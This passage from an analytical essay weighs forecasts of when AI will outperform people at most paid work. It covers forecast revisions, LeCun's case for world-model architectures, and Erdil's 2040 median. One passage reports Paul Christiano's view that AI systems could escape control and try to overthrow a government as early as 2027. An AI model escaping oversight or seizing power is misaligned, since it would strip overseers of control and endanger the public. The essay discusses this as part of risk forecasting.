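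The criticism most relevant to paid work concerns tasks outside benchmarks. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the original scenario greatly overestimates the length of research tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, and that the gap is widening. Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert quoted by Antena 3, made a broader version of this argument in January, saying that AI would need many more practical skills to handle real-world complexity and that the world's inertia would delay any complete transformation.

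Murray's second objection applies only partly to the group's forecasts, because TED-AI concerns what AI can do, whether or not anyone adopts it. The first objection still applies, because an AI that fails on vague requests and unfamiliar office systems isn't a TED-AI, however well it does on benchmarks.

### Are the forecasts too sensitive?

Lifland's dates moved the most. In August, his median for AC was January 2030. Twelve weeks later, he expected SAR, which is harder, in 2027, so his date for AC must have moved at least two years earlier. His probabilities also changed a lot. A straight line through his August figures gives AC only about an 18% chance by the end of 2027, and his chance for SAR by then is now above 50%. This comparison matters because a median alone can exaggerate a change of mind when the distribution is very wide, and his August distribution gave a 10% chance that AC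 would arrive after October 2070.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that large revisions to a forecast can be reasonable when the quantity being forecast grows exponentially. If AI's speed-up doubles every three months instead of every six, it reaches any given level in half the time, and only a few data points may distinguish the two cases.

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in April, August and November 2026, after moving them later in the revision before those. A forecaster who takes all available evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict whether the next revision will be earlier or later. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, so these are only weak evidence that Kokotajlo and Lifland had been reacting too slowly.

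Mowshowitz thinks they did react too slowly. He agrees with the direction of the latest revisions but says forecasters should have made many of them months earlier, given what OpenAI and Anthropic were saying about their own progress. He also asks whether people are really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph. Writing as thezvi, he had earlier said that anyone who made a major revision after METR's report must have made a mistake before it.

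His own forecast is a little later than the group's. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

The April revision drew on Kokotajlo's judgement and several new models that anyone could test. The November revision depended most on a single study of one company, with much of the reasoning redacted. That study justifies a higher probability for 2027 than the group gave in August, but not much confidence that SAR will arrive that year.

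### Other forecasters' reactions

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, also became more alarmed in November. In lectures published that month (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he argued that AI will probably start improving much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research, which could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He also thinks that AI systems could escape control and try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

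Christiano predicts that agents will "soon" be better than the best humans at almost everything, but "soon" is too vague to compare with the 2030 deadline. His estimates of danger are not forecasts of the 90% threshold, because an AI might be able to do great damage through hacking long before it could outperform accountants and nurses.

Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030. "By 2030" may include 2030 itself, which is after the deadline for the 90% threshold. Patel interviewed Christiano at length after METR's report appeared, so their forecasts are probably not independent of each other or of the AI Futures Project's.

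The philosopher Dan Williams is more sceptical. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), he separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and will do a growing share of AI research. As an example of progress, he cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician announced the proof in November after working with Claude, and Williams says others have verified it.

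But he thinks the feedback may be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and its effects more gradual than the AI Futures Project expects. One of his reasons is that a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the group might be right.

Williams's distinction matters here because a forecast with a deadline has to be right about timing as well as direction. The group's range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 suggests a median near the end of 2027, about 14 months after the forecast. At half the speed the group expects, TED-AI would arrive in early 2029 and still meet the deadline for remote work. At a third of the speed, it would arrive in spring 2030 and miss the deadline.

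## Yann LeCun's case that a new architecture is needed

The AI Futures Project expects descendants of today's language models to automate AI research and then most other mental work. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks no such model will reach human-level intelligence, however large it gets. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in November 2025 after about 12 years at the company, and founded AMI Labs to develop an alternative. Results from 2026 contradict several of his claims about what language models can't do, though his claims about the physical world have held up better. Even if he is right that AI needs a new architecture, somebody could find one before 2030.

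### What LeCun thinks language models lack

In March 2026, LeCun said language models were becoming "really good at generating code" but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he made the same case at a Paris conference in July.

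LeCun also compares the amount of data a language model trains on with the amount a small child sees. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) put a large model's training text at 10^13 tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic nerve fibres each carry about 10 bytes a second. On these figures, the child has taken in 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model.

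But bytes of vision are far more repetitive than bytes of text, because each moment looks much like the last. LeCun has answered that this repetition is what allows a system to learn by prediction. Another objection is that people born blind still grow up with common sense. The amounts of text and visual data also aren't so different. If people have written 10^15 tokens of public text, the top of Epoch AI's range, all of it would come to 2 × 10^15 bytes, more than the child has seen. The argument therefore depends on what text leaves out rather than on its volume.

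LeCun thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about objects and motion, because nobody bothers to write it down. In 2022, he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. 80,000 Hours points out that within months GPT-3.5 could answer this question fairly consistently, and that GPT-4 could answer it easily. Text evidently contains more about physics than LeCun thought, though answering a question about a table is much easier than carrying a tray across a room.

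LeCun also argues that language models can't plan because they lack a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action. A system with a world model can try out several actions in simulation and carry out the best one. A language model produces one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, and LeCun concludes in his lecture that such models "do not really reason". He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. The fixed computation per token matters less than it did in 2024, because reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer.

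### The argument from accumulating errors

In the same lecture, LeCun called language models "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task almost never does. LeCun thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

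The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. Reasoning models violate the last assumption. According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reconsidered its answers in its written reasoning and went back to an earlier point after a mistake. These tactics emerged from reinforcement learning; nobody had programmed them.

If a model corrects a share c of its errors before they do damage, its effective error rate falls from e to e × (1 − c). The table shows the effect when e is 1%.

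| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing 90% of errors lets the model work ten times as long for the same chance of success. That chance still falls exponentially with the length of the task, because the other 10% of errors are permanent. But if the model can always recover, its chance of being on track levels off. If it goes wrong at 1% of steps, and then has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, it will be on track about 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time in the long run, however long the task is.

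The type of work determines which calculation applies. A model can rewrite code that fails its tests, but it can't unsend an email to a client or take back a wrong dose of medicine. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for jobs where actions are irreversible or mistakes are hard to notice.

METR's results don't fit a constant error rate either. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If it had failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, it would have completed 87% of one-hour tasks and 6% of 20-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve puts the figures at 71% and 30%, so the model did far better on long tasks than LeCun's formula implies. This doesn't prove that the model corrected its errors, because differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could produce a similar pattern.

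OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a more extreme case. 80,000 Hours notes that the company's models generated over 100 billion tokens to produce it. A single chain of that length would have a 50% chance of containing no errors only if the error rate were about seven per trillion tokens, which is hardly believable. The models presumably made many parallel attempts and abandoned most of them. If the proof is correct, they reached it despite making a huge number of mistakes.

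### How LeCun's alternative works

LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022, partly to solve a problem with learning from video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that a model trained to predict a single frame learns to predict a blurry average of the plausible ones.

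A JEPA doesn't try to predict the frame itself. It learns in four steps:

1. An encoder turns what has happened so far, x, into a list of numbers, s_x, known as a representation.
2. A second encoder turns what happens next, y, into another representation, s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. It can also take into account an action, such as the movement of a robot arm, and a variable that stands for whatever x doesn't reveal.
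4. Training adjusts the encoders and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to s_y.

Since the model has to predict only s_y, the encoders can drop unpredictable details. In a video of a street, they might keep a car's position and speed and ignore the fluttering of leaves.

Training can go wrong in an obvious way. If the encoders produce the same numbers whatever the input, every prediction is perfect and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they add a term to the training objective to prevent it. One recent example is *LeWorldModel* (2026), on which LeCun worked. As *JEPA-x* (2026) describes it, training minimizes

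L = |g(S_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)|² + β × Ω(s)

S_t represents recent images, a_t is the next set of actions, g is the predictor, and s_(t+1) represents the image that follows. The first term is the prediction error. Ω is large when the representations bunch together instead of spreading out evenly in all directions, and β sets Ω's weight.

To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal. It runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites research that attributes JEPA's success at planning to combining actions with predictions of representations instead of pixels.

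LeCun's full design adds several other modules, including a short-term memory and a module that scores predicted outcomes and applies fixed penalties to unsafe ones. It also stacks several JEPAs so that the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. The LeCun lecture gives the example of a trip from New York University to Paris, where one level of the plan is to get to the airport and the level below is to get down to the street and find a taxi.

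### What LeCun and AMI Labs have shown so far

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company starts with fundamental research and, unlike a typical start-up, can't release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In March LeCun gave no date for the company's first world model. The company may have made progress it hasn't published. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarizes a September TechCrunch report on the field with the same headline.

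In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, published in October, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested whether models that learn only from text represent the world the same way as models that learn from images. For each of 1,024 matched image-text pairs, they found the ten most similar items according to each model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Random lists would overlap by about 1%.

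A small text JEPA with 109 million parameters overlapped with the vision model DINOv2 by 18.4%. The overlap was 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger, and every other language model tested also scored below the JEPA. Balestriero and LeCun attribute the difference to the training examples. Their JEPA learns from pairs of descriptions of the same scene, while a language model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation. On the same texts, next-token prediction took about 42 times as many samples as JEPA training to reach the same overlap.

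Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, quotes an AI influencer who took the study as proof that LeCun had been right. The study does support his view that predicting the next word is an inefficient way to learn about the world. But an inefficient method can still work if companies spend enough on it, and according to the study, language models become more similar to vision models as they grow. That similarity doesn't show that an AI can do useful work, though. The study's mathematical analysis also leaves out the JEPAs LeCun needs for planning, which predict the effects of actions.

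Tests of those models have given more modest results. In a comparison by *UniJEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, planned successfully 71.2% of the time. LeWorldModel's success rate was 68.9%, but it planned six times as fast and had only one setting to tune in its training objective instead of six. UniJEPA itself reached 75.8%. The comparison includes no language models, so it can't show whether these models plan better than language models do. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the idea behind JEPA but found current models brittle.

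Nobody has yet shown a JEPA doing anything like a paid job. AMI Labs itself now takes a softer position than LeCun. It presents world models as complementary to language models, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*.

### Others who doubt that scaling is enough

Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about scaling. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The result is only weak evidence about 2030, because the question didn't include a date. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released o1 only six months earlier, and some respondents might have considered today's heavy use of reinforcement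 learning a new approach.

Researchers who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic components, meaning explicit rules and facts that a program can apply reliably. He thinks language models only approximate such rules and so fail on unfamiliar cases. In 2025 he claimed vindication because newer models had begun to solve problems by writing and running code, which is symbolic. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

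Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn continually from the results of its own actions. In a September 2025 interview he called language models a dead end, because they imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world against which to judge their actions. LeCun also rejects language models but recommends a nearly opposite remedy. In his lecture, he advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except to make corrections when a plan fails. So far Sutton's method has done better. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now accounts for most training compute, although companies apply it to the language models that Sutton considers the wrong starting point.

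Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was over and that AI had returned to an age of research. He thinks the main problem is that models generalize much worse than people do. He expected an AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in five to 20 years, or between late 2030 and 2045. Even the earliest of those dates misses the deadline, though by less than a year.

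François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his view, solving a problem is little evidence of intelligence if the model has practised on a million similar ones. In August 2025 he said he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from ten years to about five, which would be around 2030.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main gap is learning on the job. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. An employee learns over months what a client likes and which shortcuts cause trouble, but a model starts each task without that experience, apart from any notes it can read. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do. He reportedly now expects superintelligence by 2030. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, also listed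 continual learning among the missing pieces and thought useful agents were a decade away. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", according to 80,000 Hours.

Companies are trying to fill this gap without a new architecture. Meta released Muse Wonder in October, and its AI chief said the model can carry information across "days, weeks, months" (Griffin, 2026, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*). Remembering that a client dislikes pie charts is useful, but it doesn't make the model a better designer. 80,000 Hours thinks more pretraining and longer context windows, which let a model read more at once, might be enough.

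Current systems already use parts of most of these proposals. They learn by trial and error, run code, check proofs with symbolic software, and keep notes between sessions. This makes it hard to test the claim that scaling isn't enough, because its supporters can count almost any improvement as the missing piece.

### What the results of 2026 show

Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, bears directly on LeCun's claim about planning. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup in early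 September.

That is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't plan or work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation treats the lower figure, 62.7%, as the fair comparison between companies. But the gap also shows how much a score depends on the software around the model. Better handling of context almost eliminated failures that someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed on the architecture.

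The games take place on small grids of coloured squares with simple rules, so they test little of what LeCun means by understanding the physical world. Pokémon FireRed comes somewhat closer. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Fable 5 completed it in 50 hours from visual data alone, around the human level. But the game's screen is far simpler than a kitchen or a building site, and many guides to the game are available online.

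AI's results in mathematics are even more impressive, but mathematicians have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Result | Verification |
|---|---|
| Six of the 50 unsolved problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, by September 2026 | Purpose-built programs can check the solutions |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude | Others have verified the proof, according to Williams |
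| 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 | Many include proofs that a computer can check; OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors |
| Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | No formal validation yet, which could take several years, according to Todd |

One part of LeCun's case is out of date, even if only the six problems in the first row hold up. His lecture lists "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as search engines and calculators among the things language models are not good for. Agents now use such tools routinely. LeCun was describing the models of early 2024, but he attributed their weaknesses to the architecture, and companies have overcome many of them without replacing it.

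His claim about efficiency holds up much better. 80,000 Hours estimates that the 100 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes result correspond to more than a thousand years of human thought. No mathematician needs nearly that long, so the result is compatible with the view, shared by Sutskever and Chollet, that people learn and generalize far more efficiently than AI. Efficiency matters less for the 90% threshold, which concerns how well AI does the work, not how much practice it needed. It would still matter for tasks with little training data, and for any version of the threshold that includes cost.

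The mathematical results also do little to weaken LeCun's argument about the physical world, because mathematics requires no knowledge of how objects behave. AI's weakness at visual and spatial projects on the Remote Labor Index fits the idea that text teaches a model too little about space and movement, but poor tools or a shortage of suitable training data could also explain it.

### Whether a new architecture could come in time

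LeCun's claim that language models won't reach human-level intelligence leaves open whether another kind of system will do so before 2030. In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would never get there (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). But in another interview that year, he said of the timing, "It's not centuries. It may not be decades. It's several years." 80,000 Hours takes this to mean that he expects AGI within several years, which could be before or after 2030.

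The larger the advance needed, the less likely it is to arrive before 2030. 80,000 Hours observes that new sources of progress, such as reasoning models, have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental ones, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), about every ten. If only a smaller advance is needed, researchers will probably make it well before 2030.

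The odds are much lower for a fundamental advance. Suppose such advances arrive at random, once a decade on average. The chance of at least one in the next t years is 1 − exp(−t/10). The deadline is about 3.1 years after December 2026, which gives 27%. But new methods take time to mature, and the transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. If the new advance needed only two years to mature, somebody would have to find it by the end of 2027, and the chance would fall to about 10%.

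AI could help with the search. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. If the same were true of fundamental research everywhere, finding the method and developing it would each take half as long, and the chance would rise to about 34%. That is probably too high, because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, whereas inventing a new way of learning depends heavily on judgement. The next fundamental advance might also not be the one that AI needs.

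On the other hand, the right idea may already exist. JEPA is four years old, and nobody has publicly tested it with anything like the compute of a frontier language model. If it or one of its rivals proved clearly better, companies could quickly start training it in the enormous data centres that Epoch AI projects they will already have.

AI might also reach the 90% threshold without meeting LeCun's standard of human-level intelligence, which includes learning new skills as quickly as people do. If only remote work counts, a language model could outperform people at 90% of economically valuable tasks and still need far more than 20 hours to learn to drive. His objection is much more serious if all paid work counts, because AI would also have to master tasks that people learn by watching and doing.

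## Ege Erdil's forecast that full automation takes until about 2040

Unlike LeCun, who thinks AI needs a new architecture, Ege Erdil expects more compute, more data and better algorithms to automate all work eventually. His median date for this is 2040. Erdil studied AI trends at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. He now works at Google DeepMind.

On 27 November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel published a podcast discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) describes their main disagreement as how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but they agree that the difference isn't huge.

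### How 20% before 2029 fits with a median of 2040

Erdil sees both a fast and a slow route to automation, so he can give an explosion before 2029 a 20% chance while keeping a median of 2040 for full automation.

The fast route is a "software-only singularity", in which AI learns to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data far more efficiently. Erdil's example is ten years of progress in six months. He told Patel that this was perhaps 10–20% likely over the next three years, which end a month before the deadline. On the slow route, AI first has to automate much of the economy, and the extra output then pays for the chips and data needed for further progress.

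Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is roughly 10% a year. To reach 50% by the end of 2040, the chance in each later year has to be only about 4%, assuming the explosion hasn't already happened. Adding 2029 at that rate gives about 23% by the end of that year. This may be too high, because it assumes an explosion would lead to full automation at once, when someone would still have to build robots.

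Erdil's median is also later because he has doubts about forecasting models. In a written discussion from November 2023 (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, in *AI Timelines*), he gave even odds that models based mainly on compute captured most of what matters. He said that if they did, he would roughly agree with Ajeya Cotra, whose median was 2036. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

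His dates have since moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 2063 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 2040 |

Patel doesn't say whether Erdil's newest date includes physical work. If it does, Erdil's date for remote work alone is presumably earlier. Kokotajlo's 2023 median for replacing remote jobs was late 2027, and he now expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's forecast has moved 23 years closer to Kokotajlo's, though Kokotajlo could still be wrong.

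Other dates attributed to Erdil refer to different events. In early 2025, he estimated that AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to bring much faster economic growth, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### What the two forecasts imply for the 90% threshold

If only remote work counts, AI more competent than any human expert would easily pass the 90% threshold. Kokotajlo must therefore put the chance of AI passing it by the end of 2029 above 50%. Erdil's estimate must be at least 10–20%, and is probably higher, because AI could outperform people at 90% of remote tasks without an intelligence explosion, even if it still failed badly at the rest. His date of 2040 is for automating every task, including the last ones, which he expects to be the hardest, so it is weak evidence of when AI will reach 90%.

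If all paid work counts, Dingel and Neiman's figures imply that AI would also have to be superior at about 81% of non-remote work, measured by wages. If half of the explosions before 2029 produced robots good enough for that by the deadline, Erdil's 20% would imply a 10% chance and Kokotajlo's 50% would imply 25%. Nobody has good evidence for the one-half assumption, but counting physical work clearly lowers the chance of meeting the threshold under both forecasts.

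### Why old skills are hard for machines

Erdil's main reason for expecting uneven progress is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes the original passage.

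Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tries to explain this by comparing AI with the brain. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip. By the age of 30 it has performed 10^23 to 10^25 operations, while the largest AI training run in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10^26. AI models also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. If the brain learned no more efficiently than AI does, AI would already be superhuman, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

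Evolution must have improved the brain's structure and the way it learns, rather than storing the skills themselves in our genes, because the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain hold around 100 terabytes by Erdil's estimate. He expects the resulting advantage to be largest for very old skills that strongly affected survival and reproduction, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much.

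Erdil argues that people misjudge which tasks are easy because they look at how much human ability varies. Mathematics looks hard because a brilliant mathematician may be ten times as productive as an ordinary one. Picking up a cup looks easy because almost everyone can do it, but that is only because evolution has made us all very good at it.

Erdil derived a rough order of automation from this. He expected AI to take over mathematics, the abstract parts of scientific research, software engineering and digital art relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. He thought AI would make senior managers more productive without replacing them, partly for legal and social reasons. His essay appeared in December 2024, before AI's big results in mathematics, and his prediction about mathematics has held up very well.

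The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he thinks it reveals more about what AI technologists value than about which tasks are hard. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, and many are hard for both, so a list of striking exceptions proves little. But Erdil's version of the paradox is narrower. It singles out skills that evolution had both the time and a reason to improve, and doesn't claim that human and machine difficulty are unrelated.

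Not all in-person work depends on these skills. Erdil points out that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but need little unusual dexterity. AI could do much of their work using a screen, a voice and fairly simple machinery. This makes the non-remote part of the threshold somewhat easier to meet, but food preparation, construction and nursing would still be difficult to automate.

Kokotajlo replies that once AI has fully automated AI research, weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil's own explanation gives this some support, because if the brain's advantage lies in its algorithms, AI needs better algorithms, and automated researchers would be looking for them. However, these researchers might need a lot of experience with real objects to tell which algorithms work. Kokotajlo's reply also applies only if AI can automate AI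 research before overcoming these weaknesses.

### Whether AI can do without data on every job

Examples of long projects and physical work are much scarcer than text. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and Barnett discuss this scarcity and the weakness of transfer learning, the ability to apply what is learned in one area to another. Better transfer would make the scarcity matter much less.

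Kokotajlo argued in 2023 that a small amount of data on long tasks would be enough. He imagined a model trained on 100 trillion short examples, each a prediction of the next moment, and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. Only one example in a million would be long. But a million seconds is about 278 hours, so 100 million such tasks would contain roughly 14 million years of full-time work. Companies couldn't collect that much from human employees. AI could generate much of this data by attempting software tasks itself, but for most other jobs it would need convincing simulations or access to real workplaces.

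Narayanan thinks that access to real organisations and their tasks will limit the speed of progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue with Cotra, he argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so on the job. Cotra asks whether AI could learn the necessary skills in areas where data are easy to collect and then apply them elsewhere.

Erdil has made a prediction that could help to settle this. He told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with a vast range, by 2027. In the 2023 discussion, Habryka and colleagues gave an example of better transfer in which a model trains on one genre of game and then quickly learns another. All three forecasters said that such progress would lead them to expect automation sooner. If AI can beat unfamiliar games after a little practice, it should also be able to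 learn an unfamiliar office system more quickly. Success at the games would be much weaker evidence of this if AI first needed millions of attempts at each one.

### Compute and experiments

Kokotajlo needs AI research to accelerate before AI has automated most other work. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gives three reasons to doubt that it will:

- A researcher's job includes much messy work besides writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general.
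- Research needs chips for experiments and data from the real world. Vastly more thinking with the same chips and data would soon run into those limits.
- Many important improvements in algorithms work only in large models, so researchers can't discover or test them without a lot of compute.

Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". In April 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration in algorithms, without much growth in compute, over the following ten years. He now gives 10–20% to a larger acceleration within three years. In annual terms, his estimate has risen from about 1% to between 3.5% and 7%.

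The first reason now looks the weakest, and it partly conflicts with his essay on Moravec's paradox, which placed the reasoning part of AI research among the first tasks to automate. By Anthropic's own measure, its AI led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, while Epoch AI's staff were still rejecting or sending back everything AI produced for their more ordinary tasks. The two measures differ greatly, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, but they suggest AI research is more automated than much other remote work.

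The argument about experiments is harder to dismiss. METR found no evidence that limits on experiments would seriously slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Kokotajlo's scenario requires progress to keep accelerating long after that. He told Patel that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027 and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot, though he admitted some uncertainty.

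In the 2023 discussion, Erdil also objected that Kokotajlo's forecast left almost no room for unexpected delays, which big projects nearly always have. Kokotajlo answered that a measured trend already includes the usual setbacks, so forecasters shouldn't subtract them again. He noted that nobody looks at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and expects the pace to halve. This is a good answer for benchmark scores and compute, which have long records, but not for steps that nobody has taken before, such as replacing all the researchers at a company.

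Erdil also expects AI to need a lot of compute to do the work itself. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but, by his estimate, only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks done by OpenAI's agent Deep Research. He thinks this speed advantage will shrink further as AI takes on harder tasks. To automate all remote work, AI would at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people who do it now.

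At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, equal to four million brains at 10^15 each. In April 2025 Erdil thought that capacity could plausibly reach 10^26 in 20 years, which requires growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI has measured much faster growth:

| Growth in capacity per year | Capacity at the end of 2029, in human brains | Capacity matches all human brains |
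|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 260 million | early 2034 |
| 3.3-fold | 1.6 billion | 2031 |

Companies will probably not sustain either rate for that long, and they will use some of the chips to train new models. Even so, both totals for 2029 are several times the roughly 54 million American jobs that people can do from home, so limited compute now looks like a weaker reason to expect a late date than it did in 2025.

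This argument also concerns replacing workers in large numbers, but the 90% threshold requires only that an AI outperform them. It could demonstrate this on a sample of every kind of task, using a small fraction of the world's chips.

### Extrapolating revenue

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that remote workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and $20 trillion worldwide, and assumes that AI will have automated remote work when its revenue reaches that much. As of April 2025, this was seven or eight years away if Nvidia's revenue growth did not slow.

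Erdil didn't expect growth to stay that fast. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He thought AI's growth rate could plausibly fall by about 30% with each doubling.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, so it would have to grow another 200-fold. The table applies Erdil's method to this revenue at three possible growth rates. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year, while the AI Futures Project's figures imply tenfold growth for the leading company.

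| Current growth per year | Revenue reaches $20 trillion if growth never slows | If the growth rate falls 30% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | early 2034 | about 2060 |
| 3-fold | 2031 | about 2047 |
| 10-fold | late 2028 | about 2036 |

Revenue would have to grow almost fivefold every year to meet the 2030 deadline. Erdil's median of 2040 falls between the last two dates in the right-hand column, so his forecast is reasonable if growth is fast now but slows as he expects.

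The $20 trillion mark is questionable, though. Competition could force AI companies to charge far less than the wages of the people they replace, so AI might automate remote work while earning only a fraction of $20 trillion. Revenue also measures what customers buy, so it can lag behind what AI can do.

### Robots and the rest of the threshold

Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be impressive, because clothes crumple differently every time. But superintelligence as defined here requires outperforming people, not just matching their speed at a simple task. Most physical jobs also include tasks where mistakes are much harder to fix than in folding laundry; a surgeon, for example, can't start again after a bad cut.

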